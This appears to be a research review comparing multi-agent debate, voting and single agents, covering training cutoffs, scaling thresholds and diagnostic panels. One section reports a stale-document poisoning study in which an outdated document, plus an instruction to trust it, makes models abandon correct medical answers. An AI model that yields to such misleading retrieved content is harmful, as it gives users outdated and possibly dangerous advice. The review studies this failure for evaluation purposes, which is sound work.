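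Suppose three models have training cutoffs of 6, 18 and 30 months ago, and each gives the answer that was right at its cutoff. If 5% of facts change each year and none changes twice, their answers are outdated on 2.5%, 7.4% and 12.0% of questions. When a fact changed between 6 and 18 months ago, the two older models outvote the newest one. A majority vote is therefore outdated on 7.4% of questions, the same as the middle model, so the user would do better to ask the newest model alone.

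A debate could beat this vote if the newest agent described the change and the others accepted it. But an older model can't easily distinguish a real new coach from one that another agent made up. The software could help by giving each agent the others' training cutoffs from a reliable list, since models often misstate their own.

No published experiment appears to have tested a debate between models with different cutoffs on facts that changed between those dates, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of question. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure suppressed independent correction on logic problems. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the activations of agents that had dropped a right answer for a peer's wrong one. In open debate, only Llama produced enough such cases to study (29), and its agents still represented their original premise internally.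 An up-to-date agent that adopts an outdated answer may likewise still represent the new fact, but reading out these hidden answers did not reliably make the group more accurate.

### When retrieval finds an old document

Retrieval can supply facts from after the training cutoff, and it works very well when the document is current. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. In one, from 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a precedent that for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies.

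Without any document in the prompt, larger models did somewhat better on questions about recent medical reversals. Accuracy rose from 61% to 70% between the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and from 64% to 74% between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1. Each gap could be due to chance, but Google's MedGemma models show a similar one. Size may help because a change made shortly before the training cutoff appears in few training documents, and larger models are better at recalling rare facts. Adding an up-to-date document to the prompt nearly erased this advantage, with all four Qwen and Llama models giving the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions.

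An outdated document could make a model give wrong answers to medical questions that it answered correctly by itself. When one old recommendation, labelled only with its year, was added to such questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 37% of them wrong and Llama 3.1 8B got 30% wrong. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model knew, the error rates rose to 75% and 66%, respectively.

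The table shows how often one outdated document overturned a right answer when the prompt included that instruction and called the document "most current".

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models abandoned more right answers in medicine and fewer in software, with no consistent pattern elsewhere. GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, abandoned 74 of 83 right answers in medicine. Models abandoned some of these answers because the prompt told them to trust the document, so the lower rates without that instruction are better evidence of how easily old documents mislead a model.

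Model size made a much clearer difference when the prompt stated the date the old advice stopped applying. In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid the first time and outdated the second. When the prompt gave dates but no explicit end date, Llama 3.1 70B switched to the new answer in 6 or 7 cases. With an explicit end date, it switched in 47 cases when the date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Qwen2.5-72B switched in all 50 with either format. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models improved much less.

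The failure with dates alone is partly reasonable, because a medical guideline from 2019 may still be in force in 2026, and its date doesn't show whether anyone has withdrawn it. This also makes outdated documents harder to deal with than fabricated ones. An outdated page may come from a court or a health ministry, so checking whether the source is trustworthy will not expose the error.

Search software can rank newer documents higher. In tests with one current and two outdated documents, this reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top.

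Records of a system's own past work can cause the same trouble. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested models on tasks using software whose behaviour had changed. All except Qwen3.8-Flash failed more often when given outdated records. Qwen3.8-Flash read back the result after every change it made and corrected its errors. Such checking requires neither a larger model nor a second agent.

### Separating search from debate

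Debate can also be combined with retrieval. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents debated whether a claim was true. One searched a stored collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searched the live web, each receiving three documents per search. After reading the other's answer, an agent could revise its query and search again. If the two still disagreed after three rounds, or if their answers scored too low on automated checks of relevance and support, a judge decided.

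The researchers tested the system on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking collections. These are average scores with GPT-4o-mini:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 47.0% |
| One agent searching Wikipedia | 44.0% |
| Debate, no search | 51.8% |
| Debate, both agents searching Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Debate, both agents searching the web | 62.9% |
| Debate, one agent searching each | 71.0% |

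Debate without search scored about 5 points higher than a single answer. Letting both agents search added another 11 points, and giving them different sources added about 8 more. By this count, search accounts for about 19 of the 24 points gained.

The single agent that searched did worse than the model with no search, and two debaters with the same kind of source did 19 points better. Jeong and colleagues attribute the single agent's errors to irrelevant or incomplete documents. But the single agent followed a different procedure from the debaters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent. The study did not test one agent with both sources, or a vote between two agents that searched separately. Either might have captured much of the gain from the second source.

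The benefit of the exchange itself is easier to see in the search queries. Letting agents rewrite these queries during the debate raised accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and one collection showed no gain. Each collection has 200 claims, so each score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

The four collections don't focus on outdated facts, and there is little sign that fresh information mattered, since two agents searching the live web did no better than two reading stored Wikipedia articles. A second searcher might be more useful for questions whose answers change, because it could find, for example, the notice that withdrew an old rule. Ahmed's larger models nearly always switched to the current answer when the prompt said when the old one had expired.

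Dividing the evidence can also save money. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), agents forecast events that happened after their cutoffs. Each agent read only about two-thirds of the available documents, which cost about 20% less than a debate in which every agent read everything.

### Outdated answers from deployed assistants

The broadest field evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The EBU reports major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. That category includes invented details as well as outdated information, so at most 20% of the answers had serious errors from outdated information.

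Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) lists some of the study's examples, including wrong answers about who was Pope or Chancellor of Germany. Both offices had changed hands in May 2025. The changes were widely covered, so the correct names were easy to find on the web by the time the report came out that October. The EBU did find some improvement since an earlier BBC study.

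Two audits from August 2026 tested AI systems on false stories rather than outdated facts. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about them. In the later cases, the models either did not find the published correction or did not use it.

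## What debate adds as the models get stronger

A stronger model makes fewer errors for debate to correct, but it may also be better at correcting those that remain. Without that improvement, scaling would gradually make debate pointless, but if it is large enough, users could gain from both scaling and debate.

Suppose a single agent is right on a share *a* of questions. In a group, the agents correct a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoil a share *s* of the right ones, so accuracy changes by

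*r*(1 − *a*) − *s* × *a*

If debate corrects 20% of wrong answers (*r*) and spoils 8% of right ones (*s*), agents that are right half the time gain 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points in accuracy. At the same rates, agents that are right 80% of the time lose 2.4 points, because they have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. But if the stronger agents spoil only 2% of their right answers, they gain 2.4 points.

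### The 45% threshold

The largest study of this question is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. Yilun Du, who proposed peer debate, is a co-author. The researchers used tasks that take many steps, such as searching the web or repairing software, instead of exam questions. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group:

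- In an independent group, agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a peer debate, three agents exchange messages over three rounds.
- In a centralised group, one agent, the orchestrator, gives work to three others and checks what they return.
- A hybrid group has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents talk to one another.

The researchers gave every arrangement a similar computing budget, so each agent in a group had less room to work than an agent working alone. These are the average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks:

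| Task | One agent | Peer debate | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third works out the effect on its operations. The independent groups, whose agents had no discussion, still scored about 55%, so parallel work alone could account for roughly three-quarters of debate's gain.

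Crafting tasks in Minecraft can't be usefully divided among agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The group spent much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. In that model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

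0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, they expect extra agents to do more harm than good. They call this capability saturation.

The evidence for this exact threshold is weak. The 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie well to either side of 45%. The 0.236 depends on only six sets of tasks, and it was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105) when the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same set. They describe saturation as their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passed this check shows that groups do better where single agents do better, which is less surprising.

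A single agent's score is also an incomplete guide to whether a group will help. Single agents succeeded on 34.4% of the command-line tasks in the sixth set, almost the same rate as in financial analysis. A centralised group lowered the rate to 27.8% on the command-line tasks but raised it by 28 points in finance. Whether a task can be divided seems to matter at least as much as how well one agent does it.

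In one check on software repair and command-line work, the rule correctly predicted for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task type whether the best of the four groups would beat a single agent. Each combination had only 20 tasks, however, so many of the individual differences could be chance. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

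Debate also helped newer models somewhat. On web research, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 40%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%. The model with the highest single-agent score gained the least, which is consistent with saturation, but three models and 100 tasks are too few to establish a trend.

The study did not test majority voting, which is its biggest gap for anyone choosing between debate and voting. The software simply put the independent groups' outputs together. The results therefore show when a group beats one agent, but not whether its discussion beats a vote.

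### How errors spread through a group

Kim and colleagues also used the agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Compared with a single agent, they put the increase at 17.2 times for independent groups, 7.8 for peer debate, 5.1 for hybrid groups and 4.4 for centralised ones.

The groups' failure rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. If one agent fails 50 tasks out of 100, a group at those ratios fails 55 to 65. The figures above don't mean that a group fails 17 times as many tasks, which is impossible because the single agent already failed about half of them.

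Central checking caught some mistakes that peers missed. Agents left out an earlier fact they needed in 24.1% of cases in independent groups, 11.2% in debates and 8.3% in centralised groups. But debate had a higher success rate than centralised groups on three of the five sets of tasks in the table. Hybrid groups, which had both kinds of checking, misunderstood messages or got in one another's way in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.2% for debate and 1.8% for centralised groups.

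In the statistical model, errors that spread between agents appear to do more damage where a single agent would already do well. This result passed the stricter check that the 45% threshold failed. However, the researchers gave each kind of group one fixed error figure for all tasks, so the analysis can't easily separate the spread of errors from other differences between the groups.

### A test with simulated customers

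In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026), Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in customer service. A language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent had to follow a written policy and change the right records. With the telephone company, the customer also had to change settings on their own device.

Yang and Shi compared one agent with a team of three copies of the same model. An orchestrator planned and spoke to the customer, a second agent used the database, and a third advised on the policy. The team could write about four times as many tokens as a single agent needed in a fairly long conversation.

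| Model | Service | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Telephone | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Telephone | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | Airline | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Telephone | 77.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Airline | 80.7% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Telephone | 91.3% | 10.7% |

The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the main technical checks, and about the same in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points. The 45% rule correctly predicted the losses above the threshold, but so would a rule that always favoured a single agent. In the two cases clearly below the threshold, where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

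Luck makes it hard to measure whether the loss grows with ability. If a single agent scores 5 points too high by chance, the model will look 5 points stronger and the team's gain 5 points smaller, which creates a false downward trend. Yang and Shi avoided this by judging each model's ability from its scores in the other two services. Their best estimate is that the team's gain falls by 4 points for every 10 points of ability, but the plausible range runs from a 15-point fall to a 7-point rise, so the test doesn't settle whether the loss grows.

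About three-quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Removing the limit helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's team match a single agent in conversations with telephone customers, but the team used 5.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5 nano's team still scored 10 points lower than a single agent.

The team also had a serious design fault. Its orchestrator could not see the list of database tools, so when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only a quarter of the time. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the list raised this to 13 of 18 orders, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with that change. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. With a different one, GPT-5 nano's airline team beat the single agent by 10 points.

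In another test, a single agent planned and reviewed every step under the same token limit as the team. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the telephone customers, it succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 12% for the team. The team therefore did worse because it divided the work or because its planner couldn't see the tools, not because of the planning and review.

None of this is direct evidence about debate, because the team divided a job among specialists, whereas debaters all attempt the same question. Yang and Shi left debate out because only one agent can speak to the customer, and the results would have depended on how the others debated between messages.

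### Microsoft's panel of doctors

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is the best-known panel system with large reported successes. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The test used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 British and American doctors (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*).

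In the accompanying preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), one language model plays all five doctors on the panel. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses and the second chooses tests. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, much like the opposing debater in Liang's method. The fourth objects to expensive tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes.

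The preprint shows what the panel adds by testing models with and without it. A comparison with doctors can't show this, because the underlying model might have beaten them alone. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the test, diagnosed 78.6% of cases by itself and about 80% with the panel, while the average gain across all the models was 11 points. This fits the idea that a strong model has less to gain, at least in accuracy. The panel still helped o3 by cutting the average cost of tests from about $7,850 to $2,400 a case.

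The 85% figure came from running several panels on the same case and combining their conclusions. The last 5 percentage points or so are therefore evidence for repeated sampling as much as for discussion.

All of these figures date from 2025, so they don't show how much a current model gains from the panel.

### Grok 4.20's agents

xAI's Grok 4.20, from 2026, is a harder case to interpret because the company promotes a mode with four agents, while the model's best-known reliability score may have nothing to do with them.

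The score comes from Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that when Grok 4.20 did not know an answer, it avoided giving a false one 78% of the time, a record at the time. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22%, compared with 64% for Grok 4 in November 2025.

xAI sells developers three versions of the model: one with reasoning, one without and one with multiple agents. The Decoder attributes Grok 4.20's general capability score to the reasoning version. It doesn't say which version achieved the 78%, but the reasoning version is the likeliest source for that too. The result is better evidence that xAI taught the model to abstain than that its agents corrected one another.

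The multi-agent version may not involve much debate. Cloudflare's developer page *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* describes agents that work in parallel on research tasks, which sounds closer to the groups that did well in financial analysis. To measure what the agents add, someone would have to run the reasoning and multi-agent versions on the same questions and report the cost of each.

### Training models to debate

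Defenders of debate argue, with good reason, that most of the negative results come from models that were never trained to debate. Developers train a model to solve problems alone, and researchers then prompt it to learn from its peers.

Greater ability alone does not seem to make models cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on tasks where agents lost nothing by helping each other and were instructed to help, and found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 did well on hidden-profile tasks, so newer models can get better at working together.

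Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will close this gap. Users had to tell models to think step by step until training made the instruction unnecessary. Epoch AI expects the same to happen to prompts that assign agents fixed roles, with models learning when to start more agents and how to share the work. Sutton's bitter lesson would then favour debate, because coordination that a model learns by trial and error could improve with more computation, even though hand-written procedures may be only a temporary aid.

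Epoch AI's main example is Anthropic's research system, which outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. The system used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison was far from equal. Epoch AI acknowledges the higher token use and that large gains require tasks that divide into fairly separate parts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained models specifically for peer debate. They started from Choi's mathematical model, in which agents count their peers' answers and belief in the right answer stays the same on average. To this they added a critique, the agent's own judgment of the arguments. In Choi's example, an agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, then adds 3 for the answers it reads, of which 1.8 goes to the right answer on average. Suppose its critique adds a weight of 1, of which 0.8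 goes to the right answer on average. Its expected belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to (6 + 1.8 + 0.8) / 14, or 61.4%.

A second round adds only another 1.0 point, because the new critique is a smaller share of the total. This, together with the growing similarity of the agents' answers, would explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

The training aims to improve the critique:

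1. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem with a known answer.
2. The software picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and puts them in a new prompt in random order.
3. The model reads both and writes several new solutions.
4. The software rewards correct answers from both rounds and penalises wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues compared this with the same reinforcement learning method without the debate step. They then ran five copies of each trained model on four mathematics tests. The table compares a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote after one round of debate.

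| Model | Training | Vote | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

As the models got stronger, debate helped less with ordinary training but more with self-debate training. The self-debate result is the opposite of saturation and suggests that the 45% threshold may partly reflect how developers train models today. But the evidence covers only three small models and one subject, and two of the four tests have only 30 problems each. Self-debate also gives a model more solutions per problem to learn from, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement.

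The comparison with voting is also unequal, because each debate used ten answers and each vote only five. When the trained Qwen3-8B voted over 32 answers on three of the tests and four on the fourth, it averaged 65.0%, more than the 61.6% it reached by debating. On that fourth test, it scored 88.4% by voting, about the same as its 88.2% by debating. A vote over ten answers on every test would show how much of the 4.9-point gain comes from the model's new skill at debating and how much from the additional answers.
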